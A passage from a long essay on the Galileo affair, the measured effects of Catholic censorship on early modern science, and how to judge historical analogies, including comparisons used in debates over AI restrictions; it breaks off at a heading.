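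Both sides were wrong about the discs. Stars are so far away that they are effectively points, but their light spreads into a small false disc as it passes through a telescope's opening. (Haqq-Misra mistakenly attributes the discs to the Earth's atmosphere.) The English astronomer Jeremiah Horrocks saw an early clue when the Moon passed in front of the Pleiades. The stars vanished all at once, whereas a real disc should have disappeared gradually.

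### The evidence in 1633

By 1633 the case for a moving Earth was stronger, mainly because Johannes Kepler had used Tycho's observations to show that the planets move in ellipses. In 1627 he published the *Rudolphine Tables* for predicting their positions, and in November 1631 the French astronomer Pierre Gassendi watched Mercury cross the face of the Sun, as Kepler had predicted. Kepler's tables were wrong about Mercury's position by less than half the Sun's width, while tables based on Copernicus's own work were wrong by about five degrees, roughly ten times the Sun's width.

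Accurate tables could not settle the dispute by themselves, because a follower of Tycho could use the same ellipses with the Earth at rest. In 1619 Kepler also published a rule that the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its distance from the Sun, so a planet four times as far away takes eight times as long to complete an orbit. The Earth fits this rule if it is a planet orbiting the Sun.

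The Tychonic system fits Kepler's rule less well. In it, the Moon and Sun both circle the Earth, and Tycho placed the Sun about nineteen times as far away as the Moon. By Kepler's rule, the Sun should then take more than six years to circle the Earth, rather than one. A follower of Tycho could reply that the rule need not apply to bodies circling the Earth, but he would have to give up an impressive regularity.

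Galileo did not use Kepler's ellipses in the *Dialogue*, and he compared Copernicus with Ptolemy while largely ignoring Tycho. He answered the old objections to a moving Earth, based on arrows and falling stones, well and much as Oresme had, by pointing out that everything in a steadily moving ship shares its motion. He also argued that the way sunspots' curved paths change over the year is easier to explain if the Earth moves.

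Galileo's favourite argument for the Earth's motion, from the tides, was wrong. He thought the Earth's daily rotation adds to its yearly motion on one side of the globe and works against it on the other, so that each place speeds up and slows down every day and the sea sloshes. This should produce one high tide a day, with twelve hours between high and low water. In the Mediterranean the interval is about six hours, which Galileo blamed on the shape of the basin.

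In 1616 Galileo claimed that the tides at Lisbon showed the twelve-hour interval between high and low water that his theory predicted. Graney reports that an Englishman, Richard White, told him in 1619 that the interval at Lisbon was six hours, as it was elsewhere. Galileo kept the theory in the *Dialogue* but left out Lisbon. He also criticised Kepler for believing, correctly, that the Moon affects the tides.

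### Riccioli's 126 arguments

Giovanni Battista Riccioli, a Jesuit astronomer, reviewed the whole dispute in his *Almagestum Novum* (1651), listing 49 arguments for the Earth's motion and 77 against it. Graney (2011) examined them all in *126 Arguments Concerning the Motion of the Earth* and found that Riccioli did not settle the matter by counting, although later writers often ridiculed him for doing so. Riccioli rejected most of the arguments on both sides. Only two of the arguments against the Earth's motion were religious, and he rejected both.

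Riccioli was a serious experimenter. To make a pendulum that beat exactly once a second, he had nine fellow Jesuits help him count its swings for a whole day. They counted 87,998 instead of 86,400, so he lengthened the pendulum and had them count for another day.

Riccioli thought two arguments against a moving Earth were unanswerable. One was the size of the stars, and the other was that no one had observed the effects a turning Earth should produce. The ship in Galileo's thought experiment moves steadily in one direction, but a turning globe carries the ground at different speeds in different places. A cannonball fired north should drift east, because the ground moves more slowly nearer the pole. A ball dropped from a tower should also land slightly to the east, because the top of the tower moves faster than the bottom. Riccioli believed that the best gunners could hit the mouth of an enemy's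 cannon, and that they would have noticed any drift.

Riccioli was right that a falling ball should drift sideways if the Earth rotates, an effect we now call the Coriolis effect. But a ball falling the full height of the Asinelli tower in Bologna, where he did his experiments, would drift only about a centimetre and a half. Isaac Newton suggested a similar test in 1679, and Robert Hooke tried it without success.

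Graney concludes that the Tychonic system fitted the available data best in 1651. He shows convincingly that its supporters had good reasons, but he gives too little weight to Kepler's work. Riccioli was also not free to decide for Copernicus. He printed the sentence against Galileo in his 1651 book and, like Buridan discussing the vacuum, knew before he started which answer he had to reach. Edward Grant thinks theology ultimately decided the question for Riccioli.

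### Why the Church acted

The documents best support the explanation that the Church was defending its authority over Scripture. Lorini raised the issue in his 1615 complaint, Bellarmine relied on the Council of Trent, and in their sentence the cardinals accused Galileo of interpreting the Bible "according to your own meaning". Protestants had been claiming the right to do that for a century. In a calmer period, the Church might have let an astronomer reinterpret a few verses, as it had with the size of the Moon.

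Other explanations account better for when the Church acted and how severely. Galileo's rivals among the followers of Aristotle had wanted to get him into trouble since about 1611, and the friars who denounced him had connections to them. The historian Mario Biagioli has emphasised court patronage. Galileo depended on the Medici for his position and on a friendly pope, Urban VIII, for permission to write, and he could lose their favour quickly. This fits Urban's sudden turn against him in 1632, but the Inquisition had already acted against Copernican doctrine in 1616, before Urban became pope.

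Urban was also angry because he felt that Galileo had deceived him, and he may have thought that Simplicio was meant to mock him. Spanish cardinals were adding political pressure by accusing him of being too soft on heretics during the Thirty Years' War. The Inquisition could have had the *Dialogue* suspended until Galileo corrected it, much as the Congregation of the Index had suspended Copernicus's book. Urban's anger helps to explain why he refused that option and had the sentence published across Europe, which was very unusual. But he could use the Inquisition against Galileo only because the Church had condemned the Copernican doctrine in 1616.

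### Was it a conflict between science and religion?

Finocchiaro argues that a real conflict remains after historians have corrected the legends. The judges who condemned Galileo saw a conflict between science and religion because they believed that Copernican astronomy contradicted Scripture. Galileo disagreed, because he did not think Scripture was an authority on astronomy. Finocchiaro also rejects the defence that Galileo was right about the Earth but reasoned badly. Galileo was wrong about the tides, but his view of how Scripture bears on science is now widely accepted.

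This supports the modest claim that serious conflicts have occurred. It also fits Gregory Dawes's argument that believers may rank God's word above human findings and act on it. It does not show that the conflicts were inevitable, since Aquinas, Calvin and Galileo all had a way to avoid them.

Some writers think the evidence at the time excuses the Inquisition. Haqq-Misra suggests that we can hardly blame the popes for being wary when the best astronomers disagreed with Galileo, and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend called the verdict "rational and just". But the blogger who reposted Haqq-Misra's essay objected that it avoids the question of why anyone should threaten a scientist with torture for his opinions. Graney, who has done more than anyone to revive the scientific case against Copernicus, still writes that "the Church did Galileo wrong".

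The evidence in 1616 gave astronomers good reason to call the Earth's motion unproven, but the theologians called it absurd and the cardinals called it false. They also never asked Tycho's followers to prove that the Earth stood still, because they assumed it did on the authority of Scripture.

The 1633 sentence made matters worse by treating it as an offence to call the Earth's motion probable. Bellarmine had promised to reconsider if someone produced a demonstration. But scientists usually reach a demonstration through arguments that are only probable at first, and Catholics could no longer defend those openly. The puzzles about star sizes and falling bodies needed more research by people free to suppose that Copernicus was right. Other astronomers could and did criticise any weak arguments Galileo made.

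### The retreat

Most astronomers accepted the Earth's motion after Newton explained in 1687 how gravity keeps the planets in their orbits. In 1729 the English astronomer James Bradley reported direct evidence of it. The stars seem to shift slightly during the year because the Earth is moving through their light, much as vertical rain seems to slant towards someone running. Friedrich Bessel made the first convincing measurement of parallax, a separate effect, in 1838.

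The Church lifted its ban in stages. In 1758 it dropped the general ban on books teaching that the Earth moves, but Copernicus's uncorrected book and Galileo's *Dialogue* stayed on the Index. In 1820 the chief censor in Rome, Filippo Anfossi, refused to license an astronomy textbook by Giuseppe Settele, a priest who treated the Earth's motion as a fact. Settele appealed to Pope Pius VII and won, and in 1822 the Inquisition ruled that censors could no longer refuse such books. The next edition of the Index, in 1835, left out Copernicus and Galileo. That was three years before Bessel measured parallax, but about a century after Bradley discovered stellar aberration.

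Pope John Paul II called for a new study of the case in 1979 and set up a commission in 1981. In a speech closing its work in 1992, he said that the theologians of Galileo's time had been wrong to think that the literal sense of Scripture determines how we understand the physical world. He largely accepted what Galileo had written to Castelli in 1613. George Coyne, then director of the Vatican Observatory, later objected that the pope had blamed unnamed theologians without mentioning the Inquisition, Paul V or Urban VIII.

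## How much did Church censorship reduce scientific work?

Church censorship probably reduced scientific work a good deal in Italy and Spain, and much less in the rest of Catholic Europe. Economists' recent estimates of the loss range from about a quarter to about two-thirds. But the estimates use different measures (the number of scientists, the number of books, or how much each scholar published), and most cover the effect of everything the Church did to stop Protestantism, not just censorship.

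### How the Index worked in practice

The Church could put a book on the Index because of its author, regardless of its contents. The first Roman Index, in 1559, condemned about 1,000 writings. In *Freedom of the Press?* (2021), the economists Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert report that more than half of these contained nothing against religion. The censors listed them only because their authors had left the Catholic faith, so even a Lutheran's book on plants could be banned.

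The popes held that the Index bound every Catholic, but it had little effect unless a local ruler enforced it. Bavaria, Portugal and the Spanish Netherlands adopted the revised Index of 1564, while France and most of Germany did not. In Spain the Inquisition published its own lists, and the Roman ones never had legal force. To enforce the Index, Venetian officials searched the customs house, bookshops and warehouses, fined anyone dealing in banned books and burned the stock.

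The astronomer Owen Gingerich spent some thirty years tracking down copies of Copernicus's *On the Revolutions*, and in 2002 he published a census of about 600 surviving copies of the first two editions. A 1616 decree had suspended the book, and in 1620 the Congregation of the Index announced which passages owners had to correct by hand, mostly to make the Earth's motion sound like a hypothesis. Gingerich found these corrections in roughly 60% of the copies that had been in Italy, but in hardly any of the others, even in Catholic France and Spain. Galileo corrected his own copy so lightly that the original words are still legible. The census shows how widely owners obeyed, but not how much astronomical work the censorship prevented, because an owner who crossed out a few sentences still had all of Copernicus's geometry and tables.

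### Did printers obey?

Becker and colleagues matched 2,118 banned authors to a catalogue of about 710,000 editions printed in Europe up to 1650. They then compared how often cities printed banned and permitted authors before and after each index appeared. A war or a plague should reduce the printing of both groups, so any extra fall among the banned authors is probably due to the ban. Within 500 kilometres of Paris, the chance that a city would print a particular banned author in a given decade fell by 23% after the Paris index of 1544. Printing of banned authors also fell after the indexes of Louvain, Venice and Parma. It did not fall measurably after the Portuguese index, possibly because printers in that region had seldom printed such authors before.

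Cities that went on printing banned authors also attracted more famous people. In a summary of their work, Becker and colleagues called censorship a "mixed blessing" for the Church because it held back dissent but lost creative minds. The pattern may also have arisen because tolerant, prosperous cities attracted both talented people and daring printers.

Censorship in Venice was light until 1547. *Censorship, industry structure, and creativity*, by Comino, Galasso and Graziano, compares Venetian printers by how much they had specialised in the kinds of books the Church later banned. It finds that censorship reduced printers' market share and made them less willing to publish new authors. Together these studies show that censors could influence what printers produced. They provide less evidence about science, because most of the censors' targets were religious books.

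### Scholars in Italy

*Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy* (Blasutto and de la Croix, 2023) covers nearly 3,000 published scholars who belonged to Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750. It measures each scholar's output by the number of publications, including later editions, in today's library catalogues. The median fell from 93 for scholars of 1470–1539 to 27 for those of 1680–1749, while in Britain and Ireland it rose from 77 to 137. At first, censorship mainly affected prominent authors. The 11% of the earlier group who had a work on the Index had published far more than their colleagues. In the later group, the share was 5% and the gap was smaller, perhaps because the ablest authors had turned to safer subjects.

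To estimate how much of the decline was due to censorship, Blasutto and de la Croix built a model. Each generation of authors learns from the books of the previous one, and printers choose between "revolutionary" books, which the Church might ban, and "compliant" ones. Let *m* be the revolutionary share in one generation and *b* the fraction of revolutionary books that censors remove. The revolutionary share in the next generation is then:

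(1 − *b*)*m*² ÷ [(1 − *b*)*m*² + (1 − *m*)²]

Revolutionary books made up an estimated 52% of books in Italy in 1470–1539, and the Church removed an estimated 18% of revolutionary books. In the model, their share rises to 54% in the next generation and keeps growing if there is no censorship, but falls to 49% and keeps shrinking if there is. Revolutionary books need a share above 50% to survive in the long run without censorship, and above about 55% if the Church removes 18% of them. Italy's share was between these two thresholds, so a fairly mild policy could turn long-run growth into decline.

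Blasutto and de la Croix concluded that without censorship the average "log publication" per scholar would have been 43% higher in 1680–1749. The 43% is an increase in a logarithm. In their model the average is 4.2 with censorship, or about 67 publications, and 6.0 without it, or about 400, which implies a sixfold difference in output. That is hard to believe, since British scholars, whom the Roman censors could not reach, averaged about 106 on the same measure. The 43% estimate also ranged from 27% to 59% when they changed their assumptions.

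They tested other explanations within the same model. Italian income per head fell by about 20%, which meant people could buy fewer books, but holding income steady raised the result by only 12%. Plague made even less difference when they measured it by how long scholars lived. Italy's urban population fell by at most 8% in the early seventeenth century and recovered by 1750, but scholars' output did not. This is reasonable evidence that poverty and plague were not the main causes, but weaker evidence that censorship was, because the model leaves out other possible causes, such as isolation from foreign universities. The decline was also not specific to science, since the sample includes lawyers, theologians and poets, and the rest of Europe overtook Italy in every field they could identify.

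In *Science under Inquisition*, Dewitte, Drago and colleagues (2023) counted scientists using biographies of 11,550 notable Europeans born between 1454 and 1618. They noticed that simply comparing Italy with its neighbours exaggerates the gap, because a scientist who fled counts both as a loss to Italy and as a gain to the country he moved to. For example, Niccolò Buccella, a surgeon who dissected corpses with his students at Padua, fled after the Inquisition threatened to arrest him in 1571 and later became the king of Poland's doctor.

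Dewitte and colleagues jointly modelled how people chose a career and a place to live. They estimated that 10.6% of notable Italians went into science under the Roman Inquisition and that 13.9% would have done so without it, a loss of about 24%. Some scientists left Italy or stayed away, so fewer young people had anyone to teach them. The rest of Europe gained the refugees but, on this estimate, lost overall, because Italy was training fewer scientists who might have moved abroad. The model assumes scientists' wages would have been the same without the Inquisition, a limitation that Dewitte and colleagues acknowledge.

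### Spain's golden age without science

Cox and Figueroa (2024), in *The Cost of Orthodoxy*, compared the share of books on science, medicine and related subjects in eight European regions from 1470 to 1700. Where an Inquisition was active, the share was 3.2 percentage points lower, a large difference when the average was only 4.8%. The number of scientific books fell too, so the lower share was not just the result of more prayer books being printed. They found no clear effect on literature. Some historians take the flourishing of Spanish painting and literature for more than 150 years under the Inquisition as a sign that it did little harm, but Cox and Figueroa reply that science did not flourish with them. Their sample of eight regions is small, however, and they count astrology as science.

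In 1559, the Spanish authorities discovered a group of Protestants in Valladolid. The crown then banned travel to most foreign universities, and anyone who owned a banned book could face death. Cox and Figueroa used a biographical dictionary to track 411 Spanish authors, and found that the share working closely with another scholar in any given year fell by about half after 1559. Economic decline can't explain this fall, because Spain's economy began to decline only around 1650.

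The timing fits less well for careers, since the clearest break in the number of people entering science came in about 1591. One of their quotations also points to an earlier start. In 1533, about 25 years before the events in Valladolid, the Inquisitor General's son warned that "silence has been imposed on the learned".

Mauricio Drelichman, Jordi Vidal-Robert and Hans-Joachim Voth (2021) used records of about 67,000 Spanish Inquisition trials to look for effects that survive today. They found that the places with the most persecution are now poorer and less educated, and that people there trust each other less. They studied the Inquisition's effect on whole communities, so we can't infer from their results how many astronomers or chemists Spain lost.

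### Catholic and Protestant cities

In *The Counter-Reformation, Science, and Long-Term Growth*, Cabello (2024) counted the scientists from 649 cities who have entries in Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia. Catholic and Protestant cities followed similar trends until the Counter-Reformation, the Catholic campaign against Protestantism. By the seventeenth century, Catholic cities had about 45% fewer scientists per head than they would have had if they had kept pace with comparable Protestant cities.

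Cabello's most striking comparison is within the Low Countries. A revolt against Spain spread throughout the Dutch-speaking region from 1566, but Spanish armies recovered only the south. Antwerp, in the south, had produced the most scientists of any city in the region, but it fell far behind in the next century. The border depended more on rivers and armies than on local beliefs, so cities on either side had been much alike. After the split, however, they came to differ in more than censorship. Many Protestants left Antwerp for the north, and the Dutch closed the river Scheldt to its shipping. Cabello allows for population growth and argues that war, plague and emigration cannot explain so large a fall, but the loss of a great port's trade is difficult to adjust for.

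His comparison of neighboring Catholic cities is more convincing. Those with an Inquisition tribunal did about 30% worse than those without one. Encyclopedias may well neglect Catholics, but that would not explain a gap between two groups of Catholic cities.

Many historians distrust such counts. Slater and López-Terrada's *Being Beyond* describes how historians of Spanish science used to answer the "Black Legend", the hostile stereotype of Spain as cruel and backward, by counting Spanish contributions. These historians stopped because fitting Spain into the usual story of the Scientific Revolution only strengthened that story. The same objection applies to counts that make Spain look bad, because someone must first decide what qualifies as science. Cabello, for example, leaves out explorers, although he says including them would strengthen his result.

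Some of the damage may have come from the religious division of Europe rather than from censors. In *Winners and Losers from the Protestant Reformation*, De la Croix and Morault treated two universities as linked if the same professor had taught at both. Just before the Reformation, about 28% of links were between a university that would become Protestant and one that would stay Catholic. In 1598–1684, only 6% were between a Protestant university and a Catholic one. Leading scholars published more at well-connected universities, so both sides lost something when fewer professors moved between them.

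### Self-censorship

In 1633 René Descartes was preparing to publish *The World*, an account of physics in which the Earth moves. He was a Catholic, but he lived in the Dutch Republic, where the Inquisition had no power. When he heard about Galileo's sentence, he wrote that he had almost decided to burn all his papers. He withheld the book, which was not published until 1664, fourteen years after his death.

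Descartes kept working, and in 1637 he published essays on optics, the weather and geometry. In 1644 he included much of the physics from *The World* in his *Principles of Philosophy*, where he defined motion so that the Earth counts as at rest in the fluid that carries it around the Sun. Readers therefore got most of his ideas, but late and with an evasive account of the Earth's motion, the point that mattered most to the Church.

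The historian Ada Palmer argues that this kind of self-censorship was the system's main effect, and that the authorities deliberately encouraged it. Censors could never read everything, so they relied on authors to censor themselves, and a famous trial frightened far more people than it punished. This explains how a tribunal with limited staff could have had a large influence. But the argument is very hard to test, because there is no record of the books that people decided not to write.

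Changes of career are equally ambiguous evidence. Blasutto and de la Croix mention Michelangelo Ricci, a Roman mathematician who gave up mathematics for canon law. He may have done so to avoid trouble with the Church, but law was also a good route to promotion in Rome, and he later became a cardinal.

### What the Church paid for

The Church also supported a great deal of science. Popes chartered and protected many medieval universities. By the early seventeenth century the Jesuits ran several hundred colleges, many of which taught mathematics and astronomy, and Descartes attended one. Cabello found that after the Reformation, Catholic universities continued to employ scientists at about the same rate as Protestant ones, although the quality of their research seems to have declined.

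In *The Sun in the Church* (1999), John Heilbron's best evidence for Church patronage is the cathedrals that doubled as solar observatories. In 1655 Giovanni Domenico Cassini built an instrument in the basilica of San Petronio in Bologna to find exactly when spring began, which the Church had to know to set the date of Easter. Sunlight came through a small hole 27 metres above the floor and made a bright disc, which crossed a line on the floor at noon. From the disc's position and size, Cassini could work out the Sun's height in the sky and its apparent width.

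Cassini used the instrument to test part of Kepler's astronomy. The Sun seems to move against the stars faster in January than in July. In the older theory, it moves at a steady speed and only looks faster when it is closer to us. For that to explain the whole difference, the Sun's distance, and so its apparent width, would have to vary by about 7% over the year. Kepler thought half of the difference was a real change of speed, so the width should vary by only about half as much. The Sun appears about 32 arcminutes wide, so the older theory predicted a change of roughly two arcminutes and Kepler's a change of roughly one. Cassini's measurements supported Kepler.

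Cassini confirmed part of Kepler's work inside a church in the pope's territory, while one of Kepler's books was on the Index for teaching that the Earth moves. He could do so because his result held whether the Earth circled the Sun or the Sun circled the Earth.

### Size, place and field

Dewitte and colleagues estimate a loss of about a quarter in Italy. Their estimate is probably the most useful, because it counts scientists and allows for those who emigrated. But it covers all of the Inquisition's work, including arrests and trials, and nobody has yet isolated the effect of book bans on science. The timing is also uncertain. Broadstreet, a blog on political economy and history, dates the start of southern Europe's intellectual divergence to the seventeenth century, decades after the first indexes of banned books.

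The effect of censorship depended heavily on where a scholar lived. Cabello found that France did better in science than its Catholic neighbours. France was also Catholic, but it did not accept the Roman Index and it tolerated Protestants for much of the seventeenth century. He also found that cities under full Calvinist control lost ground by about 25%. In his view, Protestant leaders were intolerant too, but were too divided to enforce their views widely. In a more recent presentation, *Divided into progress!*, he argues that political and religious conflict made persecution ineffective. If religion harmed science by its nature, France should have declined along with Italy, so the power to enforce orthodoxy is a much better explanation of the difference.

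The risk also varied by subject. The Inquisition ignored most scientific theories and concentrated on a few ideas, including the moving Earth, atomism, magic and fortune-telling. Gingras leaves mathematics out of his list of conflicts, but some Jesuits strongly opposed infinitesimals, the indefinitely small quantities behind early calculus. One historian has claimed there would be no calculus if they had won. Blasutto and de la Croix think this is exaggerated, because the new methods were already too successful for philosophical objections to stop them.

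In *How religion impedes science* (Why Evolution Is True, 2024), Jerry Coyne treats Cabello's research as support for the conflict thesis. He cites a related paper in which Cabello found that science stagnated between about 1520 and 1720, while religious dogmatism was strong, and grew quickly once dogmatism weakened. Marginal Revolution's *Science and religious dogmatism* (2024) points out that someone could accept these results and still think that Christianity provided institutions science needed. The dates also fit Coyne's argument poorly, because by this account science was growing before 1520, when western Europe was thoroughly Catholic. The harm seems to have come from policies that the Church adopted against Protestantism and later relaxed.

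Church censorship harmed science even though, as revisionist historians rightly point out, the Inquisition tried few scientists and punished most of them mildly. The number of trials is a poor measure of the damage because it leaves out self-censorship. Descartes, for example, suppressed a whole book of his own although the Inquisition never tried him.

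## How can a historical analogy be tested?

Church censorship harmed science in Italy and Spain, but that doesn't mean every later restriction on knowledge does the same. Anyone who draws that conclusion is arguing by analogy from a past event, the source case, to a present situation, the target case. When Yann LeCun compared limits on access to AI with medieval obscurantism, the medieval Church was his source case and the limits were his target case.

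Paul Bartha's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) sets out the usual form of analogical arguments. The source and the target are alike in some known respects, and the source has a further property, so the target plausibly has that property too, or one like it. The conclusion never follows with certainty, and Bartha reports that nobody has found an acceptable general rule for telling good arguments of this form from bad ones.

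### Which likenesses matter

Galileo made one of his discoveries by analogy. Through his telescope he saw points of light on the dark part of the Moon, just ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight. On Earth, mountain peaks catch the sunrise before the land around them does. He concluded that the Moon has mountains and made a reasonable estimate of their height.

In 1921 the economist John Maynard Keynes named three groups of features in a comparison like this one, and in 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse showed how to lay such comparisons out in a table. The positive analogy is the set of features the two cases are known to share, and the negative analogy is the set of known differences. The neutral analogy consists of features of the source that may or may not have a match in the target, and the inferred property always comes from this group.

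| Feature | Earth (source) | Moon (target) | Analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright points ahead of the edge of sunlight | Yes | Yes | Positive |
| Circles the Earth | No | Yes | Negative |
| Has mountains | Yes | Unknown before 1610 | Neutral |
| Has living things | Yes | Unknown before 1610 | Neutral |

Galileo had good grounds for inferring mountains but not living things, because on Earth mountains produce such bright points and living things don't. Hesse required a causal link of this sort between the shared features and the inferred one. She also thought an analogy fails once the target turns out to lack an essential property of the source. For example, physicists treated heat as a fluid until they found that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

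Bartha thinks both conditions are too strict. What counts as essential depends on what one is trying to infer, and some good analogies don't rest on a known causal link. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve likenesses between lightning and the electricity in his laboratory, and predicted that pointed metal would attract lightning too. He knew of no cause that connected the twelve likenesses to this prediction, but he could propose a test: "Let the experiment be made." Nobody can rerun the trial of Galileo, so people who argue from history need the causal link more than Franklin did.

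Bartha's own account requires a clear connection, in the source, between the shared properties and the inferred one, and no known reason why that connection would fail in the target. Kenny Easwaran, in a review of Bartha's *By Parallel Reasoning*, explains that Bartha divides properties into critical and secondary ones. A known difference in a critical property blocks the argument, while a difference in a secondary property only weakens it. In arguments from history the inferred property is usually an outcome, such as a decline in science, so the critical properties are the ones that produced that outcome.

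The number of likenesses matters much less. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", among swans, has the same logical properties as "has the same length as", among lines. For example, if one swan matches a second in colour and the second matches a third, the first matches the third, and the same holds for lines matched by length. Swans of the same colour gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect lines of the same length to do so.

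An extra similarity can even make an analogy's conclusion less likely. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars is colder today than it was 3.5 billion years ago, which makes it more like Antarctica. But cold makes life harder, so ancient Mars is the better candidate for life.

Bartha holds that even a good analogy only makes a conclusion plausible enough to investigate. In 1785 Thomas Reid argued that other planets might support life because they orbit the Sun and turn on an axis, as the Earth does. These similarities were weak evidence, but Easwaran describes how the comparison led people to ask useful questions about whether Mars ever had liquid water or an atmosphere.

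### How leaders choose analogies

In *Analogies at War*, Khong (1992) used interviews and declassified documents to study how American leaders decided to fight in Vietnam. He found that they used historical analogies to work out what to do, as well as to justify their decisions to others, but often used them badly. Khong says that decision-makers pick analogies "on the basis of superficial similarities" (quoted in Hornstein, 2021, *Afghanistanization*). They also favour events that come easily to mind. Mumford (2015), in *Parallels, prescience and the past*, lists some common choices, such as something the leader lived through, an event that marked a whole generation, or the last war.

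At Munich in 1938, Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and he soon took more. *Beware of Munich* (Khong, 2021) reproduces a note that President Lyndon Johnson wrote to himself about Vietnam: "To give in = another Munich. If not here—then Thailand." Senator Mike Mansfield, an old friend, repeatedly told Johnson that Vietnam was not another Munich.

Mumford argues that since 2001 politicians have increasingly chosen analogies to justify what they already believed. Supporters of the Iraq war compared Saddam Hussein to Hitler, and opponents compared the war to Vietnam. Mumford may be right about their motives, but an analogy chosen for a bad reason can still be correct.

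The historians Richard Neustadt and Ernest May recommended a slower routine in *Thinking in Time* (1986). According to *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024), officials first list what they know about a situation, what is unclear and what they are presuming. When someone offers an analogy, they list its likenesses and differences. May's rule was to keep talking until they could name at least three of each. Neustadt and May's main success story was the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when a comparison with Pearl Harbor helped persuade President Kennedy not to launch a surprise air strike. His advisers dropped less useful comparisons with Suez and the Berlin blockade.

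Making lists slows people down, which is valuable in a crisis. But all three likenesses could be as irrelevant as those between swans and lines. Differences are also easy to find. The U.S. Institute of Peace's *The Perils of a Cold War Analogy for Today's U.S.-China Rivalry* quotes the historian David Hackett Fischer, who called a perfect analogy "a contradiction in terms", since two cases without any differences would be identical. A critic therefore has to show that a difference matters to the conclusion.

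### Two studies of AI analogies

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. They deal with the early years of a new technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Critics often reject the comparison because AI is software, which is harder to detect than uranium, and because private companies lead its development. Hatz found three uses of the analogy that survive such differences:

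- Nuclear strategy supplies concepts. One proposal, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", adapts the idea of mutual assured destruction: rival states would hold back from seizing a decisive lead in AI because each could sabotage the other's systems.
- Nuclear history supplies warnings. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it, according to one work in the review, as an attempt to preserve American dominance.
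- Radical proposals from the 1940s make it easier to discuss equally radical ones today.

Hatz is right that concepts and bold proposals can be useful even when the two technologies differ greatly. But a warning is a prediction, so the two cases need to be more alike. The Baruch Plan gives us reason to expect rivals to reject an AI treaty only if the treaty would also lock in one country's lead.

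*AI is (not) the new* (Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton, 2026) argues that most comparisons between AI and older technologies are too vague about which property matters. It breaks each technology into three parts: the site, or the human activity the technology affects; the logic, or the principle it works by; and the mechanism that carries out that principle. A book's index and an AI language model can share a site, since people use both to find information. But their logic differs, because an index points to a source, while a model produces a probable answer from patterns in its training text. A library's card catalogue and a search engine have the same site and logic, and differ only in mechanism.

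Qadri and colleagues also separate structural consequences, which follow from the mechanism itself, from contingent ones, which depend on people's choices and institutions. One structural consequence of the printing press was the ability to make thousands of identical copies, without the errors scribes made when copying by hand. The split in the Catholic Church was contingent, because it also took translations into everyday languages and princes who protected the reformers. Someone who predicts that a new technology will repeat a contingent consequence therefore has to show that similar conditions exist now.

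Qadri and colleagues admit that the line between structural and contingent is open to dispute. For example, nobody can trace how a large AI model reached its answer. This may be unavoidable, or it may be partly due to decisions not to publish training data or invest in research on how models work.

### Five tests

People have compared restrictions on AI to bans on printing, AI sceptics to the philosophers who refused to look through Galileo's telescope, and various parties to the Church that tried him. Some also ask whether an AI trained on the books of 1633 would have sided against him. Five questions help in judging such comparisons:

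1. Did the source event happen as told?
2. Which property carries the inference?
3. Does the target case have that property?
4. Which contrary cases did the speaker leave out?
5. Does the argument work as well with the roles reversed?

Many analogies fail the first test because their facts are wrong. No council told Columbus that the Earth was flat, and a king, not the Church, banned Buridan's books. People get recent events wrong too. In 1979 American officials learned of a Soviet brigade in Cuba and assumed that Moscow had just sent it, but it had been there since the 1960s. The resulting dispute helped to sink an arms treaty. According to The New York Review of Books, Neustadt and May thought the officials could have avoided the dispute by asking when the unit had arrived. But a false detail ruins an analogy only if the argument depends on it. The Inquisition did not torture Galileo, for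 example, but it did ban his book, so an analogy about censorship can still hold without the torture.

The second test is harder, because any event has many properties. Galileo's judges were clergymen, not astronomers. They could punish him, and they treated it as an offence even to call the Earth's motion probable. Someone who compares a modern institution to them should say which of these facts caused the harm. The contrast between France and its Catholic neighbours suggests that the power to enforce a ban was critical and the judges' religion secondary.

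Johnson's note about Vietnam shows why the third test matters. Giving in at Munich was a mistake because Hitler wanted much more than he was asking for. Johnson had found the critical property, since he assumed the Communists would move on to Thailand. But he needed evidence of what they intended in the 1960s, and the events of 1938 could not provide it.

### "They rejected Galileo too"

People whose theories experts reject often reply that the authorities rejected Galileo too. This argument usually fails the fourth test, because it leaves out everyone the authorities rejected who was wrong.

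Suppose the authorities in some field reject 1,000 claims, and 10 of these, or 1%, later prove right. People write books about those 10 and forget most of the other 990. If the public remembers all 10 successes and only 5 of the failures, then two-thirds of the rejected claims it remembers were right, and rejection starts to look like evidence that a claim is right.

To work out whether rejection is evidence against a claim, we also have to count the claims that the authorities accepted. Suppose they accepted 200, and 150 of those were right. In total, 160 of the 1,200 claims were right, or about 13%. Learning that the authorities rejected a claim lowers its chance of being right from 13% to 1%, and learning that they accepted it raises the chance to 75%. If they had decided by drawing lots, about 13% of the rejected claims would have been right, and their decisions would not have been evidence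 either way. Rejection could be evidence for a claim only if the authorities did worse than chance.

Galileo's own career includes a contrary case, because his critics were right to reject his theory of the tides. The Inquisition also pursued magic and fortune-telling as well as the claim that the Earth moves, but people don't usually treat that as evidence that the fortune-tellers were right.

The appeal to Galileo does work against someone who says that a claim *must* be false because the authorities reject it. It can also support letting people argue for rejected ideas. If the authorities in the example silenced all 1,000 claims, they would suppress 10 right claims along with 990 wrong ones. Silencing them all would be worthwhile only if the average right claim did less than 99 times as much good as the average wrong claim did harm (990 ÷ 10 = 99). So someone can think that people who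 compare themselves to Galileo are nearly always wrong and still oppose silencing them.

The political scientist Alexander George warned that drawing policy lessons from a single case is dangerous. George and Bennett describe a method of comparing several cases on the same limited set of points, meant to discourage decision-makers from relying on one analogy. Someone who cites Galileo's trial to argue against a new restriction should therefore also consider restrictions that did little harm, and dangers that people failed to restrict in time.

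### Reversing the roles

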